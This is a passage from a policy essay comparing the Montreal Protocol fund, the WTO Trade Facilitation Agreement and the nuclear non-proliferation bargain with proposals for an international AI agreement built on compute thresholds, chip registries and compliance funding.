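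Another option is to base duties on how risky an AI system is, whatever country it comes from. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, models this on the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Governments agreed on common standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system and left other banks to national regulators. Stauffacher would likewise apply binding rules only to AI systems trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that also show capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. The rules would be identical for American, Chinese, European and open-weight models. Below the threshold, cooperation would be voluntary and each country would make its own rules. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes similar tiers, leaving low-risk AI free of international regulation and requiring licenses for riskier systems.

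The main objection to differentiated duties is that a dangerous model is equally dangerous wherever it is trained. A commenter on Miotti's draft treaty, in *International treaty for global compute caps*, uses this argument against exempting a joint international laboratory. The commenter argues that if nobody knows how to build such a system safely, it does not matter whether the builder is OpenAI, the American military or an international body. The same reasoning would rule out an exemption for India or Kenya.

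A tonne of carbon dioxide also does the same damage wherever it comes from, but the climate treaties could still set different duties because the damage accumulates. If a country with 0.1 per cent of the world's emissions is exempt, the others can still deal with 99.9 per cent of the problem. AI risk may not divide up like that. A single model that helps someone make a pathogen could do all its harm from the smallest member state. The Senate's worry about factories moving abroad would also apply with more force, since a company can move a training run to another country far more easily than it can move a steelworks.

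The objection therefore applies to setting different limits for different countries, but not to dividing the work unequally. The same limit on the most dangerous systems could apply everywhere, while requirements for registers, inspections and budget contributions increased with the amount of compute in each country. Malawi might file a short annual declaration and name an official to receive warnings. India and the United Arab Emirates would need inspectors and technical staff, and the United States and China would pay most of the costs and open their laboratories to inspection first.

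A uniform ceiling is fair only if it is high enough. At 10²⁶ FLOP, it would restrict American and Chinese companies long before it affected anyone in Brazil or Indonesia. At 10²⁴, the level in the stricter drafts, it would lock in the leaders' advantage, and developing countries could fairly revive the argument from past contribution. Otherwise, that argument is weaker for AI than for the climate, because the worst risks come from systems that nobody has built yet. The United States is also less likely to reject duties based on capability than duties based on past contribution, since capability implies no debt. Developing countries would lose a moral claim to payment, but that claim has not produced reliable money in the climate talks.

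A threshold in FLOP would go out of date even faster than the climate lists did, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a given capability needs. Stauffacher proposes that the UN's scientific panel review the figure at fixed intervals. This would avoid the climate convention's mistake of letting each country veto its own move into the group with more duties, but only if the panel's decision took effect without a fresh vote. The United States would almost certainly refuse to let appointed experts extend its legal duties, and India might too. Governments might find it easier to accept a formula agreed in advance that a large majority of members could overrule.

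Members would also have to decide which country a data centre's compute counts towards. A data centre in Malaysia might belong to an American company and serve a Chinese one. If the agreement assigned all of the centre's capacity to Malaysia, the country would have the duties of an AI power without being able to build a frontier model. It would make more sense for the host country to declare the hardware and admit inspectors, and for the developer's home government to make sure the developer tests the model.

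## Payment for the cost of complying: the ozone and trade facilitation agreements

Unlike the climate treaties, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, sets binding limits for developing countries and has a fund that pays their costs of meeting them. The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, which simplifies customs procedures, links compliance to help more loosely. Poorer members can postpone some obligations until they have received help, but donors provide it voluntarily.

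### Why India and China stayed out at first

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy this ozone. In 1985 British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve their use of CFCs.

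The original Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and a vague promise of technology and subsidies. India and China refused to join. In *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, Pfluger (2010) explains that both countries wanted rich countries to pay all the extra costs of giving up CFCs. Rich countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88 per cent of its CFCs, so Indian officials thought rich countries should solve the problem. They also feared depending on substitutes that only foreign companies could make.

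India and China used a small fraction of the world's CFCs in the late 1980s, but they had over a third of the world's people and their demand was growing fast. By 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. According to projections that Pfluger cites, growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could have raised CFC production to double its 1986 level even if all four had followed the protocol's rules.

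Members changed the terms in London in June 1990. They agreed to end the use of CFCs altogether, by 2000 in rich countries, and to set up a fund for developing countries. The fund would have $160 million for its first three years, and up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records that Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

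On the last day, India's delegate said that the original text had discriminated against developing countries and that the new one met many of their concerns. She and her Chinese counterpart promised to recommend it to their governments. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Seventeen countries joined in the first year after London, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*.

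### The terms agreed in London

A developing country qualified for the ten-year grace period if it used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the CFCs and halons (gases used in fire extinguishers) that the 1987 text covered. It also had to stay below that level throughout the grace period, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)*. Its use of CFCs could therefore grow for a while, but only up to that limit. In London, the delegate of one developing country complained that its consumption per person left it in an awkward position between the two groups.

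The Multilateral Fund must meet "all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries' compliance, meaning the costs beyond what they would have spent anyway. Contributions to the fund must come on top of other aid. A committee with equal numbers of members from developed and developing countries approves the spending.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a factory makes 50,000 refrigerators a year with CFCs. Equipment for a substitute would cost $600,000, but the factory was about to spend $150,000 replacing an old machine, so the extra capital cost is $450,000. The substitute adds $2 to the cost of each refrigerator, or $100,000 a year, while the new process saves $30,000 a year on other materials, so running costs rise by $70,000 a year. If the fund covers one year of running costs, the incremental cost is $520,000. A company from a rich country owns a quarter of the factory, and the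 fund does not pay for that share, so the grant is $390,000.

| Invented factory conversion | $ |
|---|---|
| New equipment | 600,000 |
| Less replacement already planned | −150,000 |
| Extra running costs for one year | +100,000 |
| Less savings on materials | −30,000 |
| Incremental cost | 520,000 |
| Less the foreign owner's quarter | −130,000 |
| Grant | 390,000 |

Several of these figures are open to dispute. The owner has a reason to say the old machine would have lasted another ten years, and the word "agreed" in the treaty means the committee must accept the claim before the fund pays. The fund has also compensated owners for closing chemical plants, paying $150 million to end CFC production in China and $82 million in India. TEAP, the protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, lists a further $47 million for the next stage of ending China's production of HCFCs, the chemicals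 that first replaced CFCs.

The London text also made developing countries' compliance depend partly on the help they received. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, their capacity to meet the limits "will depend upon the effective implementation" of the promises on finance and technology. A country that has taken all practicable steps but still cannot comply because the help was inadequate can notify the secretariat. This does not automatically release it from its duties, but nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against it until the members decide what to do at their next meeting. The climate convention has a similar sentence about money and technology but no such procedure.

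The protocol also penalises countries that stay out. Members had to ban CFC imports from non-members starting in January 1990 and CFC exports to them starting in January 1993. They also agreed to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those from non-members. They considered extending the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents, but concluded in 1993 that this was not feasible. Members could exempt a non-member from the bans if it proved it was obeying the limits.

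### Results, and a second bargain in Kigali

All UN member states now belong to the protocol, which has 198 parties. Members have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The fund had disbursed $876 million to 110 countries by about 1999 (India Environment Portal, *Ozone protection*). It had allocated $4.5 billion by June 2026 (Multilateral Fund, *Pioneering environmental change*). This 35-year total is about 3 per cent of the climate finance that rich countries reported for 2024.

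In 2016 members met in Kigali and extended the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced older coolants. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. China and India had negotiated together since the 1980s, but this time they accepted different schedules. India joined a smaller group of mostly hot countries that wanted more time.

| Group under the Kigali Amendment | Baseline years | First limit | Final limit |
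|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–2013 | 90% of baseline from 2019 | 15% from 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2020–2022 | 100% from 2024 | 20% from 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf monarchies | 2024–2026 | 100% from 2028 | 15% from 2047 |

A few former Soviet states have easier early limits than other developed countries. For every group, the baseline is average use of HFCs in the years shown plus an allowance for HCFCs. A later baseline benefits a country whose industry is growing, because each year of growth raises the amount it may use afterwards. It also gives factories a reason to increase production during the baseline years.

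Almost every member has met its first target. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), and the fund has approved first-stage plans for 91 countries at a cost of $174.5 million. These results are early, since India's group faces no limit until 2028.

In November 2026 the fund's members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, down from a then-record of just under $1 billion for the previous period (IISD's *ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*). TEAP had estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so the agreed sum covers 41 to 57 per cent of that estimate. The secretariat calls the package adequate, but many delegates said it fell short (EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695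 millones de dólares* (2026)). Only $360 million is new money. The other $335 million is left over from earlier years, which suggests that slow projects as well as tight budgets have held back spending.

### Why the bargain worked

The order of events is the best evidence that the fund mattered. India and China stayed out in 1987, although the protocol already had a ten-year delay and a trade ban. They agreed to join only after the parties added money and firmer promises on technology in London. Pfluger concludes that these payments were the main reason both countries joined, and that the threat of trade sanctions helped.

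Still, at the London meeting the ban on imports from non-members was only six months old, and the ban on exports to them was more than two years away. The Chinese and Indian governments could both see that the cost of staying out was about to rise. China wanted to keep exporting refrigerators to members. India exported few such goods, but Pfluger thinks it also joined partly to avoid sanctions. The export ban most threatened countries with no CFC factories of their own, since they would lose their supply. As in the earlier worked example, a penalty for staying out would have reduced the payment needed to bring a country in.

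The payments were affordable because substitutes for CFCs were cheap. DuPont, the largest producer, first complained that alternatives would be costly and unrealistic, but then developed them fairly quickly and had a new product to sell. Consumers did not mind which gas their refrigerators used. If giving up CFCs had meant giving up refrigerators, $4.5 billion would have covered little of the loss.

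The small number of producers made the rules easier to enforce. An inspector could visit all of China's twelve CFC factories and India's four, and once the factories closed, the thousands of workshops that bought from them had to change too. The workshops still needed help. Two-thirds of India's users of ozone-depleting chemicals were small or informal businesses, and the government did not know how to find them all.

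One treaty cannot show how much each factor contributed. The fund probably persuaded India and China to join when they did, but the price was reasonable only because the substitutes were cheap and staying out was becoming costly. Pfluger doubts that other treaties can reproduce this combination. Some of the payers doubted it too, and in London the delegate of one major prospective contributor said that the fund should not become a precedent for other negotiations.

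### Cheating and waste

Payment did not always produce lasting compliance. The fund had paid China to close its CFC factories and convert its foam industry. But in 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, had been rising for several years when they should have been falling. They detected the rise by measuring the air, since official reports had not revealed it. Scientists later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where investigators found foam makers using newly produced CFC-11. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again.

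Scientists also find more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product in chemical plants, than governments' reports imply, and this discrepancy is still unexplained. Members asked for more analysis in November 2026 but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. The global network lacks stations in much of the South. EcoPortal reports that possible host countries were worried about legal liability and control over their data.

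Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories in China and India earned carbon credits for destroying HFC-23 and sold them for many times what the destruction cost. Some appear to have made more of their main product so that they would have more HFC-23 to destroy. The ozone fund creates less incentive to do this because it pays only a factory's incremental cost, so the factory makes no profit from the grant. Factories can still inflate their claims, or secretly produce the gas after they receive the grant.

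### Customs duties that wait for help

The Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since February 2017, requires WTO members to publish their customs rules, speed up the release of goods and coordinate border agencies. These reforms benefit the country that makes them, but a poor government may lack the computers and trained officials to carry them out. The agreement therefore lets each developing country sort its own obligations into three categories.

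| Category | When the duty binds |
|---|---|
| A | When the agreement takes effect, or a year later for the least developed countries |
| B | On a later date that the country chooses |
| C | On a later date, and only once the country has gained the capacity through outside help |

A country lists the help it needs for each category C duty, looks for a donor and notifies the WTO of the date by which it will comply. If the help does not arrive in time, the country can ask for an extension. If it still lacks the capacity after that, a group of experts examines the case. Donor countries agree to facilitate assistance, but no donor owes a fixed amount.

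The system has brought in nearly all of the WTO's members, with 162 of 166 having ratified the agreement by 4 December 2026, according to the WTO's *Members finish review of Trade Facilitation Agreement, agree steps to boost implementation* (2026). Since the end of 2021, the overall implementation rate had risen from 71.6 to 89.6 per cent, and the rate for the least developed countries from 34.2 to 72.3 per cent. One member told the WTO that it had cut border crossing times from 72 hours to 30 minutes. The implementation rates rely on governments' own notifications, so they may overstate how well customs posts work in practice.

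The remaining duties are mostly the hard ones, such as a "single window" where traders submit all their documents at once. In 2025 the WTO's aid office surveyed the 97 members with category C duties. The 54 that replied had 688 of these duties between them. Governments were still looking for help with 354, or just over half, according to the Trade Facilitation Agreement Facility's *Mobilization of Assistance and Capacity Building* (2025). Donors had arranged to support 99, and countries had already carried out 50. Governments were not actively looking for help with the other 185, for unknown reasons.

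Sixty-nine per cent of these countries did have at least one donor. Of the 17 that had none, 13 were French-speaking. The usual difficulty was that donors offered standard projects that did not match what the countries lacked. They paid for studies or websites, but seldom for buildings, equipment or the series of steps that a complicated reform needs. Some countries could not keep their new trade websites up to date after the project ended.

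Countries may also put measures in category C that they could afford themselves. Thirteen members have carried out 41 category C measures with their own resources. Others will take much longer. The WTO TFA Database (2026) lists one member whose aid-dependent measures run until December 2040.

The aid office was supposed to help countries that found no other donor, but it has received no new contributions for four years and can no longer fund grants, according to the Trade Facilitation Agreement Facility's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In 2025 it spent about 890,000 Swiss francs, more than half of it on staff, and committed another 850,000 to grants for the next two years. In October, several groups of developing countries expressed concern about the office's future (WTO's *Trade Facilitation Committee advances TFA review and discusses implementation support* (2026)). Developing countries will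 need help soon, since about a third of all category C measures fall due between 2026 and 2030 (World Trade Scanner's *WTO Members Advance Review of Trade Facilitation Agreement Implementation*).

The category C rule reliably protects the country, which does not have to comply until it has the capacity. It gives everyone else a weaker guarantee than the ozone fund does, because the duty goes unmet if aid falls short. A slow border mainly harms the country itself and its trading partners, but an unmonitored data centre could endanger people elsewhere, so an AI agreement could not safely let duties such as monitoring data centres wait until a donor volunteers.

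### What an AI fund could pay for

A fund could estimate the cost of many duties in the AI proposals in the same way as the cost of converting a factory. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a country would need $1 million a year for an inspection office, $300,000 for a chip register and $200,000 for staff to handle incident reports. It would have spent $250,000 of this on cybersecurity anyway, so the incremental cost is $1.25 million a year. For 100 countries the total would be $125 million a year, a little over half of what the ozone fund will have available annually from 2027. Many countries would need less because they have few chips to register.

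The ozone fund has already paid for something similar by financing training for customs officers and national ozone units, the small government offices that run the phase-out. An AI inspection office would need money every year, since inspectors' salaries continue after the office opens. The trade websites show what happens when a donor pays only for setup. The fund could withhold each year's grant until outside assessors had confirmed that the office was working. A proposed UN Global Fund on AI would support general capacity-building without tying the money to any safety duty.

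Forgone AI development is much harder to price than a closed CFC factory, whose owner could use its accounts to show what it had earned. If a low ceiling on training stopped Indonesia from building a national model, nobody could say whether that model would have found users, been overtaken within six months or transformed the economy. A government might exaggerate its plans, or announce an ambitious project to get money for cancelling it, much as some factories produced extra HFC-23 to be paid for destroying it.

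The ozone fund could also stop paying once a factory had converted, because the substitute did the same job. A country that gives up its own frontier model has no safe substitute to install. It could use another country's model, but would then depend on that country, as India feared with CFC substitutes. A compliance fund could therefore cover the administrative duties, but addressing the loss from a ceiling would require either access to models and compute or a ceiling high enough that few developing countries would reach it.

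Different duties could also start at different times. Naming an official to receive incident warnings costs little and could bind every member at once. A chip register might follow after two years, and an inspection office once the fund had paid for it. Members could copy the limit in the ozone grace period and allow a delay only while a country's compute stayed below a set level, so that a country with large data centres could not wait indefinitely. A chip shipment that would take the country over that level would have to wait until the inspection office was open. Chip sellers and their governments would then have a reason to make sure the office was funded.

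A ban on supplying chips to non-members would resemble the ozone trade ban, and might be easier to enforce because so few companies make advanced chips. A wider ban on goods made with AI from non-members would face the same problem ozone negotiators had with circuit boards. Hidden training would also be harder to detect than hidden CFC production, because scientists found the illegal CFC-11 by sampling the air far from the factories, and a secret training run leaves nothing comparable to sample.

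## Technology in return for restraint: the nuclear bargain

While the ozone fund pays factories to give up a dangerous product, the nuclear bargain lets countries have a dangerous technology for civil use on condition that they never make a bomb with it. Its terms are in the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Researchers have since proposed similar terms for AI, with advanced chips in place of uranium.

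### What each side promised

The NPT allows the five members that tested nuclear weapons before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep them, but forbids them to help others get them. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons and opens its civil nuclear sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments set up in Vienna in 1957. IAEA inspectors check that nobody diverts uranium or plutonium to a weapon by comparing a plant's records with their own measurements and by using seals and cameras.

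In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with regard for the needs of developing areas. Article VI commits them to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. These promises are much vaguer than the duty to admit inspectors, which requires a country to bring its inspection agreement into force within eighteen months of the start of talks. Articles IV and VI contain no sums, dates or procedure for judging compliance.

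The treaty's main attraction was probably security rather than technology. Most countries had no prospect of building a bomb and wanted assurance that their neighbours would not build one either. The treaty gave them this while asking them to give up little, and the United States and the Soviet Union both pressed their allies to sign. Few developing countries fear their neighbours' AI models in the same way, so an AI agreement would have to attract them more through what it supplies.

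### Technical cooperation

Developing countries receive civil nuclear technology most regularly through the IAEA's technical cooperation programme. Governments propose projects every two years. Once the IAEA's board approves them, the agency sends equipment and experts or pays for training abroad. A project might equip a radiotherapy ward, or release sterilised tsetse flies so that the wild population dies out. *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon* (Davenport, 2022) mentions the agency's work on food insecurity and public health, which is much less well known than its inspections. About 150 countries and territories take part, and most of the money goes to health, farming and nuclear safety.

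In the early 2020s the programme's main fund aimed to raise only about €90 million a year in voluntary contributions, or roughly €600,000 for each participating country. Inspections cost about €150 million a year, mostly funded by members' mandatory dues. Developing countries have long complained that the half of the bargain they care about has less secure funding.

The programme is also a weak reward for restraint, because it serves members of the IAEA whether or not they have joined the NPT. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and never signed the treaty, still receives help. In the speech *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, Ford (2018), an American assistant secretary of state, presented the programme as a benefit of the non-proliferation regime. That is true in a looser sense, since suppliers would share less if they did not trust the inspections. But few poor countries got the nuclear power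 stations that Article IV seemed to offer, and in Africa only South Africa has a working one.

### Supplier clubs, slow disarmament and the exception for India

In 1974 India, which had not joined the NPT, tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on conditions for nuclear sales. During the 1970s American officials also blocked or restricted sales of equipment for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. In 1978 the United States made nuclear sales conditional on inspection of all the buyer's nuclear sites, and the group did the same in 1992, according to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017).

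The controls had a sound purpose, since the same equipment can make reactor fuel and bomb material. But the exporters wrote them outside the treaty, and most developing countries had no vote on what their "inalienable right" would include. Some American deals go further and require the buyer to give up making nuclear fuel altogether. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) discusses this "Gold Standard" agreement, whose terms the United Arab Emirates accepted in 2009.

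The older complaint is that the nuclear powers have not disarmed enough. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, so they have done more than some critics acknowledge. But most of the cuts followed deals between Washington and Moscow as the Cold War ended, and the last treaty limiting their arsenals expired in February 2026. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

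In 2008, at American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its 1992 rule. India agreed to admit inspectors to its civil reactors and to continue its pause in testing, but it kept its weapons and its military plants. In return, it gained the nuclear trade that other countries had given up the bomb to get. Supporters of the deal could say that it brought more Indian reactors under inspection than decades of isolation had. But the deal also gave NPT members reason to think that a sufficiently important country could do better by staying out of the treaty.

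Resentment has made it harder to strengthen inspections. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had hidden a nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA then drew up a stricter inspection agreement, the Additional Protocol, which countries may accept or decline. Brazil has long declined it, citing the nuclear powers' failure to disarm.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 led to a similar quarrel over exports. Its Article XI discourages members from restricting one another's trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes. The Australia Group, an informal club of exporters, kept its own export controls anyway, and Iran and others demanded that the group drop them for members of the convention. But the convention gives no country a right to keep chemical weapons, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. The convention has therefore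 avoided the division between haves and have-nots that causes so much bitterness in the NPT.

### Why members kept the treaty

Almost every country belongs to the NPT despite these grievances. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nobody can say how much of the difference is due to the treaty, since American alliances and threats also kept several countries from building a bomb.

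The Non-Proliferation Treaty initially ran for 25 years, after which members had to decide whether to extend it for further fixed periods or make it permanent. Many developing countries wanted fixed periods, because each renewal would have given them a chance to demand progress on disarmament. But in 1995 they agreed, without a vote, to make the treaty permanent. South Africa helped broker the terms, which included tougher reviews every five years, the completion of a nuclear test-ban treaty by 1996, and efforts to create a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Governments finished the test-ban treaty on time, but it has never entered into force. The Middle East zone has not been created, and the 2015 and 2022 reviews ended without an agreed document.

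The decision suggests that most members valued the treaty more than they resented it, though the United States also lobbied hard for the result. Countries that cared about disarmament still got a poor deal, because they gave up their best leverage in exchange for promises that the nuclear powers could delay keeping.

The treaty's record may be getting worse. Belfer Center (2025) calls past efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons mostly successful, but says the possibility is growing that more countries will acquire them. In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear programme. Iran was an NPT member, though the IAEA's board had just found it in breach of its inspection agreement.

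### Did civil help spread the bomb?

The bargain would defeat its own purpose if civil nuclear technology made weapons more likely. Fuhrmann (2009) found in *Spreading Temptation* that it did. Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civil nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000, and found that recipients were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they faced security threats. This held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann also did case studies of India and Pakistan, and concluded that no nuclear assistance is proliferation-proof.

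In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the IAEA's own technical cooperation, the most widely available source of nuclear assistance, which earlier studies had ignored. They found a link between weapons programmes and aid on the fuel cycle, the steps that turn uranium into reactor fuel and deal with it after use. Such projects are a small part of the IAEA's programme, so the finding gives little reason to stop other aid, such as radiotherapy machines.

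Causation could also run the other way, because a government already considering a bomb has good reason to seek civil help. Suppliers also chose their partners for strategic reasons. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of Fuhrmann's later book, they used nuclear aid to strengthen alliances, weaken adversaries and secure oil. The cases include American aid to Iran under the Shah, Soviet aid to Libya, and French, Italian and Brazilian exports to Iraq. Some of these recipients had strong reasons to want a bomb regardless of the aid.

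Miller asked the narrower question of whether power reactors make a weapons programme more likely, using data on every country in every year from 1954 to 2000.

| Country's situation that year | Chance of starting a weapons programme | Programmes started (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% | 1 |
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% | 14 |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% | 4 |
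| No power reactor operating or under construction | 0.20% | 11 |

The lower half of the table seems to support Fuhrmann, but it depends on four cases, including Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons programme began. Miller then used logistic regression to control for wealth and industry. Countries that were building or running reactors had 40 per cent higher odds of starting a weapons programme, but the difference was not statistically significant. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Reactors did not clearly help countries to get a bomb either. Four of the nine countries that sought one while they had a nuclear power programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight that had no such programme.

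Miller gives two reasons why reactors might hold a country back from building nuclear weapons. Reactors attract spies and inspectors, so a weapons programme beside them is harder to hide. Israel, North Korea and, after 1981, Iraq all made progress towards a bomb in secret without a power programme. Reactors also make a country depend on imports, so it could lose its fuel if it were caught seeking a bomb. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

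The data include only 15 weapons programmes, so a moderate effect could easily go undetected. Miller and Fuhrmann also measured different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began to build a reactor. These countries may have gained knowledge without the inspectors and fuel contracts that come with a large plant. Miller does not dispute that knowledge helps, and thinks testing the point would be almost circular.

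Others dispute which kinds of nuclear help are dangerous, or whether such help is dangerous at all. Matthew Kroenig, one of the scholars who replied to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010), has linked proliferation to sensitive transfers of enrichment technology, plutonium extraction and bomb designs. Hymans (2011) argues from the history of Yugoslavia that civil cooperation can even slow a weapons programme, because it gives scientists more independence and chances to work abroad. Although this is only one country, it shows that aid need not strengthen the officials who want a bomb.

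The safest reading is that the type of help and the supplier's continuing hold over it matter more than the amount.

### Chips in place of uranium

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes its name from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing civil nuclear technology. It proposes that the United States and its democratic allies found a group that most countries willing to follow its rules could join. Members would hold frontier AI systems on their territory to common safety standards. They would also cooperate to keep dangerous systems, and the chips and cloud computing needed to build them, from countries outside the group. The members that gain most from AI would have to share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South.

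In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) divides similar functions between two institutions. An International AI Agency would write safety standards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. A country could regain access by bringing its rules into compliance.

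| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | O'Keefe | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most members must | Give up nuclear weapons and admit inspectors | Regulate frontier AI and help to deny it to outsiders | Regulate frontier AI and track advanced chips |
| They receive | A right to civil technology, plus voluntary aid | Subsidised models, computing, training or cash | Permission to import chips, plus help with skills and infrastructure |
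| Leading countries must | Negotiate on disarmament | Meet the same safety standards and fund the benefits | Meet the same safety standards |
| A country that breaks the rules | May face the UN Security Council | Loses membership, chips and software | Cannot import advanced chips |

For the poorest countries, subsidised models or cash would be worth more than permission to import chips. O'Keefe wants recipients to choose the form of help and to shape the whole package from the start, partly because many in the Global South think the IAEA's programme has fallen short. But like Article IV, neither proposal sets a sum or a formula for who owes it.

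These proposals are fairer than the NPT in one respect, because the safety standards would bind American companies too. Belfield still expects critics to say the chip agreement unfairly divides countries that are allowed to have a dangerous capability from those that are not. The founders would also control admission. O'Keefe suggests that the group could at first resemble CoCom, the committee through which Western countries restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. In that case, it would begin as the kind of supplier club that developing countries resent in the nuclear regime. The United States has already tried ranking buyers unilaterally. A Biden administration rule sorted the world into three groups for chip exports, and the Trump administration then moved to repeal it (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

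China's role is harder to settle. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than one that includes it. O'Keefe leaves the question open but admits that a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken a group that China had not joined, since an expelled member could buy chips from China. The nuclear precedent is mildly encouraging, because the rival suppliers wanted similar restraint from their customers, which made threats to withhold technology more effective. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* notes that the United States and the Soviet Union competed to sell reactors to developing countries while also signing arms control agreements. Miller adds that the Soviet Union used fuel supplies and inspections to control its clients' programmes.

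### How far the analogy holds

Advanced chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear goods. Belfield cites a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list, whereas one to three companies dominate many steps in making AI chips. A chip registry could start with reports from six American and Taiwanese companies, and it would cover only about one in every 400,000 of the world's chips.

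Checking how a country uses the chips is harder. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and a bomb typically needs about 90 per cent, so inspectors can tell them apart by measuring the enrichment. No instrument can distinguish a chip training a medical model from one training a model to design pathogens, and a single model may be able to do both. Inspectors could check how many chips were working together and for how long, and then test the finished model. O'Keefe would leave models without dangerous capabilities to national law, which would help, but models would have to be tested first to find out which ones qualify.

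The overlap between civil and dangerous uses also makes exclusion much harsher. A country that cannot buy highly enriched uranium loses very little, because few civil activities need it. As O'Keefe acknowledges, AI chips have far more harmless uses. Cutting off a country's chips could harm its hospitals, banks and universities. The threat of a cutoff gives governments a stronger reason to comply, but members might hesitate to carry it out, and the countries affected would see it as an attack on their development.

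A supplier can enforce its terms long after selling a reactor because the reactor needs new fuel every year or two. It has no such leverage over a copied AI model, which needs no resupply. Belfield replies that training a frontier model still takes expensive equipment and huge amounts of electricity, which inspectors can find. This is a good answer for models that nobody has built yet, but not for published or stolen ones.

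O'Keefe worries that a member could collect chips and model weights and then leave the agreement. North Korea did something like this with nuclear technology. It joined the NPT in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty requires only three months' notice and does not oblige a departing member to return what it has received. Belfield expects chips to go out of date so fast that a country without new ones could not compete at the frontier. Such a country could still be dangerous, though, and better algorithms would let it do more each year with the chips it had kept, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink in this way.

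Nuclear inspectors also had more time. The IAEA did not settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, about thirteen years after its founding. Belfield likewise expects the AI institutions to take years or decades to build, and concedes that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would weaken the case for these institutions.

Miller's findings support supplying AI in forms that keep the recipient easy to monitor and dependent on the supplier, such as registered chips that need a renewable licence, or access to a model on someone else's servers. These forms also leave a developing country most exposed if a supplier changes its mind. The NPT has no good solution to this, because Article IV gives members a right to technology but does not oblige any particular supplier to sell it. An AI agreement could require suppliers to deliver to any member that has passed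 inspection, and let an independent panel decide disputes.

An AI agreement would also need a rule against exemptions like India's. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, recommends that the United States continue to develop secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, under safeguards that protect the American lead in AI computing. Such deals could give the two Gulf governments much of what they want without their joining the agreement. If they could buy better chips as outsiders than Kenya or Brazil could as members, few countries would see a reason to accept inspectors.

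## A share of benefits in return for supplies: viruses, genetic resources and the seabed

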